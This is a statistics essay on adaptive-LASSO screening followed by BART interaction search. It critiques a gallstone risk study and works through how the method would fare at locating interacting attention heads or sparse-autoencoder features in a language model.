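# Sparse variable selection followed by tree-based interaction search: can it find what drives a neural network's behaviour?

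## The two-stage method and the clinical study that used it

Variable selection means finding the few quantities, among many measured, that matter to an outcome. For example, a doctor may have dozens of measurements on each patient and want to know which are associated with a disease. This is harder when quantities act together. Two drugs can each be harmless alone but dangerous in combination, and an analysis that takes one drug at a time will miss the danger. An interaction is the part of such a combined effect that the sum of the separate effects does not predict. A main effect is the change in the outcome when one quantity changes, averaged over the states of all the others.

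The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of variables. There are p(p − 1)/2 pairs among p variables, so 38 variables give 703 pairs and a thousand give 499,500. A common approach is to first discard most of the variables with a fast method, which statisticians call screening, and then search the remaining variables for interactions with a more flexible one. One such combination screens with the adaptive LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients exactly to zero, and searches with BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

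Large neural networks pose a similar problem. A language model computes its answer with thousands of internal parts, and researchers who want to know why it gave a false answer or refused a harmless request have to find the parts responsible. The two-stage method might find them if two assumptions hold. The first, sparsity, is that only a few parts or interactions matter to the behaviour. The second, additivity, is that the joint effect of several parts is the sum of their separate effects. Neither assumption implies the other. A behaviour could depend on two parts that work only in combination, which is sparse but not additive, or on ten thousand parts that each add a small amount, which is additive but not sparse.

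*Bayesian Hybrid Machine Learning of Gallstone Risk* (Chakraborty and Mukherjee, 2025) applies the whole procedure to hospital data, on a scale small enough for a reader to follow each number.

### The data and the screening stage

The data describe 319 people who attended an outpatient clinic in Ankara between June 2022 and June 2023. Esen, Arslan and colleagues collected the data for *Early prediction of gallstone disease with a machine learning-based method* (2024), which tested whether routine measurements could reveal gallstones without an ultrasound scan. The outcome is whether a person had gallstones. Of the 38 variables, eleven cover demographics and medical history, such as age, sex and diabetes. Fourteen describe body composition, mostly from bioimpedance, which estimates water, fat and muscle from the body's resistance to a weak electric current. The other thirteen are blood tests,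 including vitamin D, haemoglobin and C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation.

Ordinary linear regression gives every variable a coefficient and chooses the coefficients that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. None of them comes out at exactly zero, so nothing drops out. The LASSO adds a charge for the size of the coefficients, and with a high enough charge some of them go to zero. The adaptive LASSO makes the charge unequal:

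$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\sum_{j=1}^{p}x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}\hat w_j\,|\beta_j|,\qquad \hat w_j=\frac{1}{|\hat\beta^{(0)}_j|^{\gamma}}$$

Here y is the outcome of person i, x the value of variable j for that person, and λ the overall strength of the penalty. The first-pass estimate in the denominator of the weight usually comes from ordinary regression, and γ is a positive number the analyst picks. A variable with a small first-pass estimate gets a large weight and therefore a heavy penalty. If all the weights are 1, the formula is the plain LASSO.

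*The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) works out what this does in the simplest case, where each coefficient has a single noisy observation. The plain LASSO pulls every estimate towards zero by λ. The adaptive version pulls it by λ divided by the estimate's own size to the power γ, so it barely changes large estimates and removes small ones. With λ = 0.5 and γ = 1, a first estimate of 4 shrinks to 3.5 under the plain LASSO and to 3.875 under the adaptive one. A first estimate of 0.6 shrinks to 0.1 under the plain LASSO, while the adaptive penalty of 0.83 sets it to zero.

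The adaptive LASSO became popular because of a theorem that Zou proved about growing samples. If λ grows at a suitable rate, the probability that the method picks exactly the right variables tends to one. It also estimates their coefficients as precisely as if the right variables had been known in advance. The plain LASSO has no such guarantee, because an irrelevant variable that correlates in the wrong way with the relevant ones can make it keep choosing the wrong set, however large the sample. Zou's theorem assumes that the expected outcome is a weighted sum of the variables (additivity), that some of the true weights are zero (a mild form of sparsity), and that no variable is a linear combination of the others.

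The gallstone data fit that last condition poorly. Two of the 38 variables are body fat and lean mass, both as percentages of body weight, so one is almost exactly 100 minus the other. *Gradient boosting models for gallstone disease classification* (Hasan and Puspita, 2026) lists group averages for the same people, and the two variables' averages add up to 99.91 both with and without gallstones. Ordinary regression can hardly separate the effects of two such variables, so it divides the effect between them more or less by chance. Chakraborty and Mukherjee took their first-pass estimates from ordinary regression, so the weights for variables like these must have depended a good deal on chance.

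They chose λ by ten-fold cross-validation, which means fitting on nine tenths of the people, measuring the error on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every tenth has had its turn. Thirteen variables survived:

- coronary artery disease, hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats) and diabetes;
- extracellular fluid, total body fat ratio, bone mass and visceral fat area;
- HDL cholesterol, the liver enzymes AST and ALP, CRP, haemoglobin and vitamin D.

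Age, sex and body mass index were among the 25 variables that the sparse regression dropped, although the study's introduction names women, people over 40 and people with obesity as groups at higher risk. They could still be relevant. Bone mass and haemoglobin, for instance, both differ between men and women and could be proxies for sex. A sparse regression keeps a small set of variables that together predict the outcome well, and these need not be its causes.

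### Searching the survivors with trees

A decision tree predicts by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. It might first ask whether CRP is below some threshold, then, for those above it, whether haemoglobin is below another, and attach a number to each end point. BART adds up many such trees. Chipman, George and McCulloch (2010), in *BART*, wrote the model as

$$y=\sum_{j=1}^{m}g(x;T_j,M_j)+\varepsilon$$

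where T stands for the questions in tree j, M for the numbers at its end points, g for the number that the tree assigns to a person with measurements x, and ε for random noise. For a yes-or-no outcome, the software turns the sum into a probability. A tree that asks about one variable only can express nothing but a main effect. A tree that asks about two or more can express an interaction between them. Nobody has to specify in advance which interactions to look for, and that is the attraction of BART as a second stage.

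A prior, the probability assigned to each possible tree before the model is fitted to the data, keeps the trees small. In the standard version, a node at depth d splits with probability 0.95/(1 + d)², so the first split is nearly certain and each further layer is much less likely. Trees with one, two or three end points have prior probabilities of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.28. An interaction needs at least two splits, and therefore three end points, so 60 per cent of the prior weight lies on trees too small to hold one. A second prior keeps the numbers at the end points near zero, so no single tree dominates the sum.

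The program fits the trees by making repeated small changes. It takes one tree at a time, works out what the other trees leave unexplained, and proposes adding, removing or changing a question. It accepts or rejects the proposal at random, with odds that depend on how well the new tree fits and how probable it is under the prior. After a warm-up period, each full pass through the trees yields one draw, a complete set of trees that is plausible given the data. Chakraborty and Mukherjee used 20 trees, a warm-up of 250 passes and 1,000 iterations.

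A thousand sets of 20 trees are not something a person can read, so the study reduces them to two scores. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2022), in *Visualizations for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, give both in the form that the study uses:

$$\mathrm{VImp}_r=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_{rk}}{c_{\cdot k}},\qquad \mathrm{VInt}_{rq}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_{rqk}}{c_{\cdot\cdot k}}$$

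The left-hand score, the inclusion proportion, is the share of questions in draw k that concern variable r, averaged over the K draws. If a draw contains 40 questions and 8 of them are about CRP, its share in that draw is 0.2. The right-hand score is the share of pairs of successive questions in which one is about r and the other about q, in either order, again averaged over the draws. A tree that splits on CRP and then, in one branch, on haemoglobin adds one to the count for that pair.

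Both scores measure how often a variable or a pair appears, not the size or direction of its effect. Because the scores are shares of a total, some pair will always rank first, even in data with no real interactions. The pair score comes from *bartMachine* (Kapelner and Bleich, 2013), which describes the software used in the gallstone study. Kapelner and Bleich left open how to decide which pairs are significant. For single variables, they offer a test that shuffles the outcomes and refits the trees many times to see how high a variable's share rises by chance. Chakraborty and Mukherjee do not report using this test. They also do not report averaging over repeated fits, whereas Kapelner and Bleich averaged over 25 fits when they demonstrated the pair score. Chakraborty and Mukherjee did examine how much each score varied from draw to draw, which gives some protection against the spurious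 pairs that Inglis and colleagues warn appear when there are many trees.

Nine of the thirteen variables ranked highest: CRP, vitamin D, extracellular fluid, bone mass, hyperlipidaemia, visceral fat area, haemoglobin, diabetes and coronary artery disease. The study carried forward the four pairs of variables that stood out on the heatmap to the next step of the analysis.

The full 38 variables make 703 pairs, but the 13 that passed the linear screen make only 78. The screen therefore removed 625 pairs (89 per cent) before BART started, including every pair that involves age or sex. Whether this matters depends on heredity, the assumption that variables which interact also have main effects and so survive a linear screen.

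These data may not have needed screening. Chakraborty and Mukherjee justify it partly by the amount of computation BART needs in high dimensions, but 38 variables is not high-dimensional by usual standards when there are 319 people, more than eight per variable. Kapelner and Bleich note that the number of variables has little influence on BART's running time compared with the number of observations, and they fitted it to 100 variables and 500 observations as a routine example. The other justification, that removing noise variables makes the tree scores easier to read, is more plausible. Running BART on all 38 variables would have tested this, but the study does not include such a run.

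The stages can also run in the opposite order. In *Statistical strategies for constructing health risk models with multiple pollutants*, Sun, Tao and colleagues (2013) screened air pollutants with a decision tree, then used the LASSO or one of four other methods to select among those that remained. A tree does not require effects to be linear or additive, so it is a less restrictive first filter. In their simulations, the two steps together identified the important variables better than one step when there were many candidates, though no method was best in every setting.

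### The four interactions in the final regression

BART gives no coefficients that a clinician could quote, so Chakraborty and Mukherjee finished with a logistic regression. This models the logarithm of the odds of having gallstones as a weighted sum of the nine variables and four interaction terms. An interaction term is usually the product of two variables, but they instead used expressions taken from simple differential equations, meant to reflect how one bodily quantity changes with another.

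| Pair | Rating from the BART scores | Term in the regression | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin D and extracellular fluid (ECF) | strong, highly stable | ECF × log(1 + vitamin D) | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.07) |
| CRP and haemoglobin | strong, stable | CRP / (1 + haemoglobin) | −17.93 (−24.45 to −11.47) |
| Vitamin D and hyperlipidaemia | strong, stable | −2 × vitamin D × hyperlipidaemia | −3.54 (−9.54 to −0.22) |
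| Bone mass and diabetes | moderate to strong, good stability | bone mass² × diabetes | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) |

Two of the four intervals exclude zero. The pair of vitamin D and extracellular fluid, whose BART scores had indicated a strong and highly stable interaction, had a coefficient near zero. The prescribed formula may have had the wrong shape for a real interaction, or the successive splits may never have reflected one, but the study gives no way to tell which.

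The CRP and haemoglobin result has a different problem. Chakraborty and Mukherjee take it to mean that low haemoglobin makes inflammation more dangerous, but the printed equation implies that low haemoglobin weakens the effect of CRP. CRP also has a main effect of 1.92 in the regression, so one extra unit of CRP changes the log-odds by 1.92 − 17.93/(1 + haemoglobin), which is about 0.80 at a haemoglobin level of 15 and about 0.29 at a level of 10. The cause may simply be a minus sign lost in print, since the accompanying text also describes CRP as falling with haemoglobin, while the differential equation has it rising.

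There are too few cases to estimate the joint effect of vitamin D and hyperlipidaemia. Only eight of the 319 people in Hasan and Puspita's table had hyperlipidaemia, and all eight were in the gallstone group. With no counterexample among the controls, almost any large positive effect fits the data equally well, so the estimated size depends largely on the regression's prior, a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5. The coefficient of hyperlipidaemia was 0.23 with an uncertainty of 4.87, almost the same as the prior. The printed signs again contradict the text. Two negatives make the joint effect positive, which would mean that more vitamin D raises the risk in people with hyperlipidaemia, but Chakraborty and Mukherjee describe it as protective.

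All the intervals are probably too narrow as well, because the study used the same people's data to select the four pairs and to estimate the intervals. Chakraborty and Mukherjee list the single hospital, the moderate sample and the lack of follow-up as limitations, and they call the interactions "hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory".

### No test on held-out patients

The study uses the selected variables and interactions in three models and compares their AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient a higher score than a random healthy person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. BART reached 0.932, logistic regression 0.894, and a random forest, another method that combines trees, 0.853.

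Chakraborty and Mukherjee describe no held-out patients for this comparison, and there seem to have been none. Each model's recall, the share of positive cases that it finds, corresponds to a whole number of people out of 161: 142 for BART, 138 for logistic regression and 128 for the random forest. One entire group has 161 members, so the scores cover everyone in it. Cross-validation at this point would not have been a fair test either, because the LASSO and BART had already used all 319 people to choose the variables and the pairs. A fair test would set some people aside before the screening or repeat both stages within every fold.

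This inflates some models' scores more than others'. In a demonstration on car prices, Kapelner and Bleich found that BART explained 98 per cent of the variance among the cars used for fitting and 85 per cent in cross-validation. Two other analyses of the gallstone data tested models on people left out of the fitting. Esen and colleagues held back 30 per cent of the people and classified 85.4 per cent of them correctly with their best model. Hasan and Puspita ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times, and their best model, an ensemble of boosted trees in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones, reached an average AUC of 0.862. None of these models is the one in the clinical study, so the gap between 0.862 and that study's 0.932 does not measure its overfitting, but its AUC on people not used for fitting would probably be nearer 0.86. There is also no comparison of the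 final regression with and without its interaction terms, so nobody knows whether the interactions improve the predictions.

The sources disagree about how many people had gallstones and which label marks them. Chakraborty and Mukherjee count 158 people with gallstones and 161 without. Esen and colleagues report the reverse, but their own figures by sex (90 women and 68 men with gallstones) add up to 158. They also code gallstones as 1, whereas UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gallstone* (2025), the page that distributes the data, codes them as 0. If 158 is the correct number of people with gallstones, the recalls out of 161 measure how well the models recognised people without them.

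The gallstone study therefore illustrates the procedure clearly but is weak evidence that it works. The study had no known correct answer to compare its results with, no new patients to test them on, and too few variables to make screening difficult.

### From patients to the parts of a network

A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and turns each into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists, one layer after another. The intermediate numbers are called activations. A neuron is a single element of a layer that computes one activation. An attention head is a larger component that carries information from one position in the text to another, such as from a name to a later pronoun. Models have dozens to thousands of heads.

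Researchers can also divide up the activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or a particular city.

This work repeatedly uses two kinds of intervention, ablation and steering. Ablation means removing a part by setting its activation to zero or an average value, and measuring how the behaviour changes. Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations to push the behaviour one way or the other.

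Applying the two stages to a neural network requires counterparts for the patient, the variable and the outcome. The variable becomes a unit, which is anything the method may select as a driver of behaviour, whether a word of the prompt, an attention head, a neuron or an SAE feature. The outcome becomes the response, a number that measures the behaviour. It is often a log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a certain answer.

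| | Gallstone study | Words of a prompt | Attention heads | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place of the patient | one person | one copy of the prompt with some words masked | one run with some heads removed | one text, or one run with some features removed |
| In place of the variable | a measurement, such as CRP | whether a word is present | whether a head is in place | how strongly a feature is active, or whether it is in place |
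| In place of the outcome | gallstones or none | log-probability of the original answer | log-probability of the correct answer | a score for the behaviour, such as a false statement |

Suppose a model correctly completes a sentence about the capital of France, and a researcher wants to know which heads are responsible. She runs the model a few thousand times on the same sentence, each time keeping each head with a fixed probability p, the keep probability, and removing the rest. Each run gives one row of data, with a one or zero for each head to show whether it was kept, and the log-probability of "Paris". The adaptive LASSO selects the heads with a clear separate effect. BART then looks for interacting pairs among them, using trees whose splits are very simple because they depend only on whether a head was kept. The result holds only for that sentence, so the researcher needs rows from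 many sentences to learn about capitals in general.

The scale is much larger in a neural network. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads in each layer has 1,024 heads and 523,776 pairs of heads. An SAE with 65,536 features has more than two billion pairs. Nobody can test every pair at that size, so some kind of screening is necessary. One step of the gallstone method also fails when the data have more columns than rows. Ordinary regression then has no unique solution, so the researcher has to get the first-pass estimates for the adaptive weights from another method. Zou allows for this in principle, since the theorem also holds for cruder first estimates as long as they approach the truth as the data grow.

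The final step of the study has no obvious counterpart for neural networks. Physiology gives some idea of how vitamin D and blood fats might influence each other, but researchers usually have no such knowledge about two attention heads and would have to use a plain product term.

The two settings differ mainly in where their data come from. A clinic has to work with the patients who come in, whose measurements are already correlated. Vitamin D averaged 17.8 in the gallstone group and 24.9 in the other, but a single blood test cannot show whether a low level helps stones form, results from them, or accompanies some third condition. CRP may likewise be high because the stones are already there, as Hasan and Puspita note, and a doctor cannot switch off a patient's CRP to check.

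A researcher can do exactly that with a network. She can measure the interaction between two units without fitting any trees by running the same input four times: with both units in place, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. Say the log-probability of the answer is −5.0 with neither unit, −4.8 with the first alone, −4.9 with the second alone and −1.0 with both. If the separate effects, 0.2 and 0.1, simply added, the log-probability with both would be −4.7. The remaining 3.7 is the interaction for that input, with all other units held as they were.

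Random removal also makes the columns of the data independent, which avoids the correlation between body fat and lean mass that caused trouble in the clinical study. Repeating a run gives practically the same number, so whatever the regression fails to explain is its own misfit and not noise in the network's output. Fresh runs for a held-out test take only a little computing time. However, a network with half its heads missing is in a state that it never reaches in ordinary use, and setting a unit to zero can give a different answer from setting it to its average. A researcher can avoid such artificial states by recording activations on ordinary text without altering the network, but the features then vary together in ways that depend on the text, which brings back the clinical study's problem of correlated variables.

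## What theory says the screening stage keeps and loses

A screening stage can keep a unit that does not matter, which wastes some time in the second stage, or drop one that does, which no later step can undo. Given enough data, the theorems about the adaptive LASSO rule out both mistakes when the response is a weighted sum of the units. When it is not, the screen keeps units that have a main effect, so it can drop a unit that is essential to a behaviour but has no main effect.

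### When the adaptive LASSO selects the right units

Zou's theorem, which assumes an additive and sparse truth, describes a fixed list of variables and a number of observations n that grows without limit. It also needs a good first estimate, for instance one whose error shrinks as fast as 1/√n, and a penalty that grows at the right speed:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt n}\to 0,\qquad \lambda\,n^{(\gamma-1)/2}\to\infty$$

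With γ = 1, this means that λ has to keep growing, but more slowly than √n. The first estimate of a relevant variable approaches its true coefficient, so its weight approaches a constant and the penalty becomes negligible relative to the growing evidence. The first estimate of an irrelevant variable shrinks towards zero, so its weight grows without limit.

Screening reliably keeps units with small coefficients only when there is enough data. In an experiment with a few thousand runs, a unit whose true coefficient is smaller than the error of its first estimate looks the same as an irrelevant one.

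The plain LASSO has a further requirement, usually known as the irrepresentable condition, which limits how closely the relevant variables can imitate an irrelevant one. In Zou's version, some list s of plus and minus ones must satisfy

$$\left|C_{21}C_{11}^{-1}s\right|\le 1$$

where C₁₁ holds the correlations among the relevant variables and C₂₁ those between the irrelevant variables and the relevant ones. In words: predict an irrelevant variable from the relevant ones by regression and add up the coefficients with the signs in s. If the total exceeds 1 in size for every choice of signs, the plain LASSO will not settle on the right set at any sample size.

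Zou built an example with three relevant variables, correlated at −0.39 with each other, and one irrelevant variable, correlated at 0.23 with each of them. Regressing the irrelevant variable on the relevant ones gives coefficients of 0.23/0.22, or about 1.05 each, so even with mixed signs their total is above 1 in absolute value. Zou simulated 100 datasets per setting. The plain LASSO found the true set at some value of λ in 55 per cent of them with 60 observations, and in 53 per cent with 300 observations and much less noise. The adaptive LASSO with γ = 1 improved from 67 to 100 per cent between the same two settings.

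This advantage matters for features recorded on ordinary text, because those features vary together. It matters much less in a random removal experiment, where the columns are independent, so C₂₁ is close to zero and the plain LASSO meets the condition automatically.

When there are far more units than runs, a researcher may want a first step that takes less computation than a regression. Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, set a more modest goal called sure screening. It requires that all the important variables survive with probability tending to one, possibly along with many unimportant ones. Their method correlates each variable separately with the outcome and keeps those with the largest correlations in absolute value, for instance the top n/log n. With 65,536 SAE features and 2,000 runs, that would leave 263 features, and 34,453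 pairs instead of about two billion. Under certain conditions, the guarantee holds even when the number of variables grows exponentially with the sample size.

A high rank is weak evidence by itself, because with thousands of candidates some will correlate strongly by chance. That is acceptable in a screen, which is meant to avoid dropping important variables. But "important" here means having a nonzero coefficient in a linear model, which *Ultrahigh dimensional variable selection* (2008) describes as an "important, but limited" context. Neither this theorem nor Zou's guarantees anything about a unit that acts only in combination with others.

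### Heredity, the assumption that connects the two stages

Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2013), in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, start from the model

$$y=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jx_j+\sum_{j<k}\Theta_{jk}x_jx_k+\varepsilon$$

and distinguish two versions of heredity. Under strong heredity, a nonzero interaction Θ between two variables implies that both have nonzero main effects. Under weak heredity, at least one of them does. The gallstone procedure relies on the strong version, because it searches only among pairs of survivors. To allow for weak heredity, it would have had to pair each of its 13 survivors with the 25 discarded variables as well, which makes 403 pairs instead of 78.

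Bien and colleagues collect several arguments for heredity. One, from the statistician David Cox, is that large main effects are more likely than small ones to come with appreciable interactions. Another is that models with heredity tend to need fewer measured variables. When they classified olive oils by their fatty acids, a model with heredity and five coefficients needed four of the acids on average, while a model without it needed six. That saving hardly matters for a neural network, where measuring another unit takes almost no extra work.

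Whether a variable has a main effect can depend on where another variable's scale puts zero. Suppose y = x₁x₂, with no separate x₁ or x₂ term, and x₂ is a temperature. On a scale that reads 10 degrees higher, the same relationship is y = x₁x₂ − 10x₁, which includes a main effect of x₁. Few measured quantities have a specially meaningful zero, so Bien and colleagues regard heredity as the default and its violation as a special case.

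The argument is less reassuring for the parts of a network, because there zero often does have a special meaning, which is that the unit is missing. Also, however the equation is written, a screen measures a unit's average effect over the states of the other units, and in a removal experiment that average depends on the keep probability.

### Two units under AND, OR and XOR

Suppose a response depends on only two units out of a thousand. The experiment keeps each unit independently with probability p, and writes x = 1 for a unit in place and x = 0 for a missing one. The response is 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 if it does not. The two units can combine in three simple ways:

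- AND: the behaviour needs both units, for example one head that locates a name and another that copies it into the answer.
- OR: either unit is enough, as with backup attention heads, which do the work of a head that is missing.
- XOR ("exclusive or"): the behaviour appears when exactly one unit is present, like two negations in a prompt that cancel each other.

The main effect of unit 1 is the average response when it is in place minus the average response when it is missing:

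$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{AND:}\quad & E[y\mid x_1=1]-E[y\mid x_1=0]=p-0=p\\
\text{OR:}\quad & E[y\mid x_1=1]-E[y\mid x_1=0]=1-p\\
\text{XOR:}\quad & E[y\mid x_1=1]-E[y\mid x_1=0]=(1-p)-p=1-2p
\end{aligned}
$$

Under AND, unit 1 makes a difference only when unit 2 is present, which happens with probability p. Under OR, unit 1 makes a difference only when unit 2 is missing. Under XOR, unit 1 always makes a difference, but it switches the behaviour on when unit 2 is missing and off when unit 2 is present, so the two effects partly cancel. The interaction is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR, regardless of p.

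| Rule | Main effect | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Removing one unit from the intact network (p → 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | p | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| OR | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| XOR | 1 − 2p | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |

An experiment that removes a random half of the units gives both members of an XOR pair a main effect of exactly zero. By contrast, removing one unit at a time from the intact network detects XOR but misses OR, where the remaining unit still produces the behaviour. A researcher who used only single removals would conclude that neither unit in an OR pair matters, although removing both would abolish the behaviour.

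The keep probability also affects how additive a behaviour looks. At p = 0.9, the best weighted sum of the two units explains 95 per cent of the variance in the response under AND, 78 per cent under XOR and only 18 per cent under OR. The figure for OR is low because the response changes only when both units are removed, which happens in one run in a hundred. XOR is as far from additive as a rule for two units can be, so a good additive fit at a high keep probability is weak evidence that the behaviour is additive.

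Larger groups make matters worse. Under AND, one of k units matters only when the other k − 1 are all present, and under OR only when they are all missing:

$$\text{AND: } p^{\,k-1}\qquad\qquad \text{OR: } (1-p)^{k-1}$$

For five units and p = 0.5, the AND and OR formulas both give a main effect of 0.0625. At p = 0.9, the main effect is 0.66 under AND but 0.0001 under OR, so an experiment that removes a random tenth of the network will almost never detect any of five interchangeable units. XOR extends to k units as parity, which depends on whether the number of units present is odd or even. Its main effect is (1 − 2p) to the power k − 1, which for five units is 0.41 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 0.5.

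### Adaptive weights and weak main effects

The adaptive weights penalise these units most heavily. One member of an OR pair at p = 0.9 has a main effect of 0.1. Its penalty is nine times that of a unit with a main effect of 0.9 when γ = 1, and 81 times when γ = 2. With one noisy observation per coefficient and λ = 0.05, the plain LASSO keeps a unit with an estimate of 0.1, but the adaptive LASSO with γ = 1 raises the penalty to 0.5 and removes it. A small enough λ would keep the unit, but it would also keep every irrelevant unit whose first estimate reached 0.1 by chance.

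No choice of λ helps an XOR pair at p = 0.5. Its initial estimates are only sampling error, like those of an irrelevant unit. As runs accumulate, these estimates shrink towards zero and their penalty weights grow without limit. The same property makes the method reliable when effects are additive, but here it makes losing the pair more certain as the researcher collects more runs.

When units outnumber runs, Zou suggests taking the first estimates from ridge regression, which charges for the squared size of the coefficients:

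$$\hat\beta^{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\top}X+\kappa I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Here X is the table of units by runs, I is the identity matrix and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is always unique, and none of its coefficients is exactly zero, so every unit gets a finite weight. Zou left open whether these estimates are accurate enough for the selection theorem to hold in this setting. Fan and Lv show that when κ becomes very large, the ridge coefficients rank the units in the same order as their separate correlations with the response. A heavily penalised first pass therefore ranks units roughly by their main effects, and the weights then exaggerate the differences between units.

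Fan and Lv propose running the correlation screen first, until fewer variables than observations remain, and then applying a method such as the adaptive LASSO. For 1,024 attention heads, it is simpler to fit an ordinary regression, which needs only a few thousand runs. The same regression on an SAE with 65,536 features needs well over 65,536 runs.

### Screening for interactions directly

*High-Dimensional Interactions Detection with Sparse Principal Hessian Matrix* (Tang, Fang and Dong, 2020) points out that a two-step method which misses a weak main effect cannot recover the interaction afterwards, and that the risk grows with the number of variables. The paper's alternative has no screening step and does not assume heredity. It estimates a matrix whose entry for each pair of variables is the average second derivative of the expected outcome with respect to that pair, and it applies a LASSO-type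 penalty that sets most entries to zero. In a model with main effects and pairwise products, the entry for two different variables is exactly their interaction coefficient. The method relies on assumptions about how the variables are distributed, but the paper counts statistically independent variables among the suitable cases.

In a random removal experiment at p = 0.5, the idea can be applied by coding each unit as +1 when present and −1 when missing, then averaging the product of the two codes and the centred response for each pair. The average is −0.5 for an XOR pair and close to zero for every other pair.

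Searching all pairs raises the statistical threshold for detection only a little. With 2,000 runs, the largest correlation expected by chance is roughly 0.08 among 1,024 single heads and 0.11 among their 523,776 pairs, so an interaction has to be only slightly stronger than a main effect to be detected. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because half a million averages are easy to compute but the two billion needed for an SAE are not. A pairwise search also misses a parity of three units at p = 0.5, which is uncorrelated with every pair.

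Tang and colleagues also describe a screen that examines one variable at a time but correlates it with the squared response. This screen can find a unit that acts as a gate. For example, let y = x₂ + x₁x₂, with units coded as +1 when present and −1 when missing. When unit 1 is present, y is 2 or −2, and when it is missing, y is 0. The average of y is 0 in both cases, so unit 1 has no main effect, but the average of y² is 4 with the unit and 0 without it. The screen also misses a pure XOR pair at p = 0.5, because the response has the same distribution with or without unit 1, so no statistic computed from one unit and the response can detect the effect.

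A researcher who controls the network can also take a random state, switch one unit, rerun the network, and average the absolute change in output over many starting states. For XOR, this average is 1 at every keep probability p, because changes of opposite sign no longer cancel. Testing 1,024 heads with 50 starting states takes about 51,000 runs. The test still misses an OR pair when p is close to 1, because the other unit is almost always present and keeps the output from changing.

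Nzekwe, Kim and Mostafa (2024), in *Interaction Selection and Prediction Performance in High-Dimensional Data*, compared penalised regressions with random forests on simulated data with and without heredity. Each method did best in at least one scenario. They also warn that the LASSO often misses interactions with weak main effects, even when the analyst includes all the products as extra columns. One reason is that it tends to pick a single variable from a correlated group, which is less of a problem when the experiment makes the units independent.

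### Changing the keep probability

The derivation suggests changing the keep probability p as a simpler remedy. At p = 0.7, the main effects for two units are 0.7 under AND, 0.3 under OR and −0.4 under XOR, so a linear screen has a fair chance of finding all three. For groups of five, the effects shrink to 0.24, 0.008 and 0.026 respectively. An experiment could use several keep probabilities, with low ones for redundant units and high ones for units that must all be present. But a low p removes most of the network's parts, and the network may then not show the behaviour at all.

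Some combinations stay hidden whenever all units share the same keep probability p, whatever its value. Suppose y = x₁(x₂ − x₃), where each x is 1 if the unit is kept and 0 if it is dropped. The main effect of unit 1 is the average of x₂ minus the average of x₃, which is p − p = 0. Giving each unit its own keep probability solves this. With 0.8 for unit 2 and 0.6 for unit 3, the main effect of unit 1 becomes 0.2.

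Theory supports the use of unequal probabilities. *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions* (Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach, 2019) studies ID3, a standard algorithm that grows a decision tree one question at a time. The paper considers functions that depend on only k variables, where k is about the logarithm of the total number of variables. It proves that ID3 learns any such function in polynomial time once a small random disturbance has shifted the probabilities of the individual variables. The result assumes that all the other variables have no influence, which is unlikely to be strictly true of the parts of a language model. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) also shows that such a disturbance does not always make these methods work.

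### Greedy trees and staircase functions

Trees can represent any interaction, but the usual algorithm for fitting them, CART, can miss one because it is greedy. At each node it splits on the unit most strongly correlated with the response among the runs that reached that node, and it never revises the split. For an XOR pair at p = 0.5, neither unit correlates with the response until the tree has split on the other.

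Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, turned this long-standing observation into a theorem. With d units and n runs at p = 0.5, the chance that the path of a given input through the tree ever includes a question about either member of the pair is at most

$$\frac{2(\log_2 n+2)}{d-1}$$

For 1,024 heads and 2,000 runs, that is 2.5 per cent. With a million runs it rises only to 4.3 per cent, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of runs. The same limit applies to random forests. Trees need a small d to find such a pair. Screening is supposed to make d small, but the linear screen discards the pair in the process.

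Tan and colleagues also work out which functions greedy trees can learn. Any function of units coded as +1 and −1 is a sum of products of units, each with its own coefficient. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, call such a function a merged staircase if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new unit. The function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ has this property because each term adds one unit, but z₁z₂z₃ alone does not because it adds three at once. Greedy trees can learn a function with this property from a number of runs proportional to log d, except in rare cases where coefficients cancel exactly, but they need a number that grows exponentially with d to learn a function without it.

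The merged-staircase condition is weaker than heredity. In x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, unit 3 has no main effect and the three-way interaction has no pairwise interaction beneath it, yet unit 3 has a clear effect once a tree has split on units 1 and 2. Similarly, in the gate y = x₂ + x₁x₂, a tree splits on unit 2 first and then finds unit 1 in both branches, but an adaptive LASSO run before the tree would have discarded unit 1. For behaviours of this kind, the linear screen removes interactions that the trees could have found alone, which is a reason to run the trees first, as Sun and colleagues did with air pollutants.

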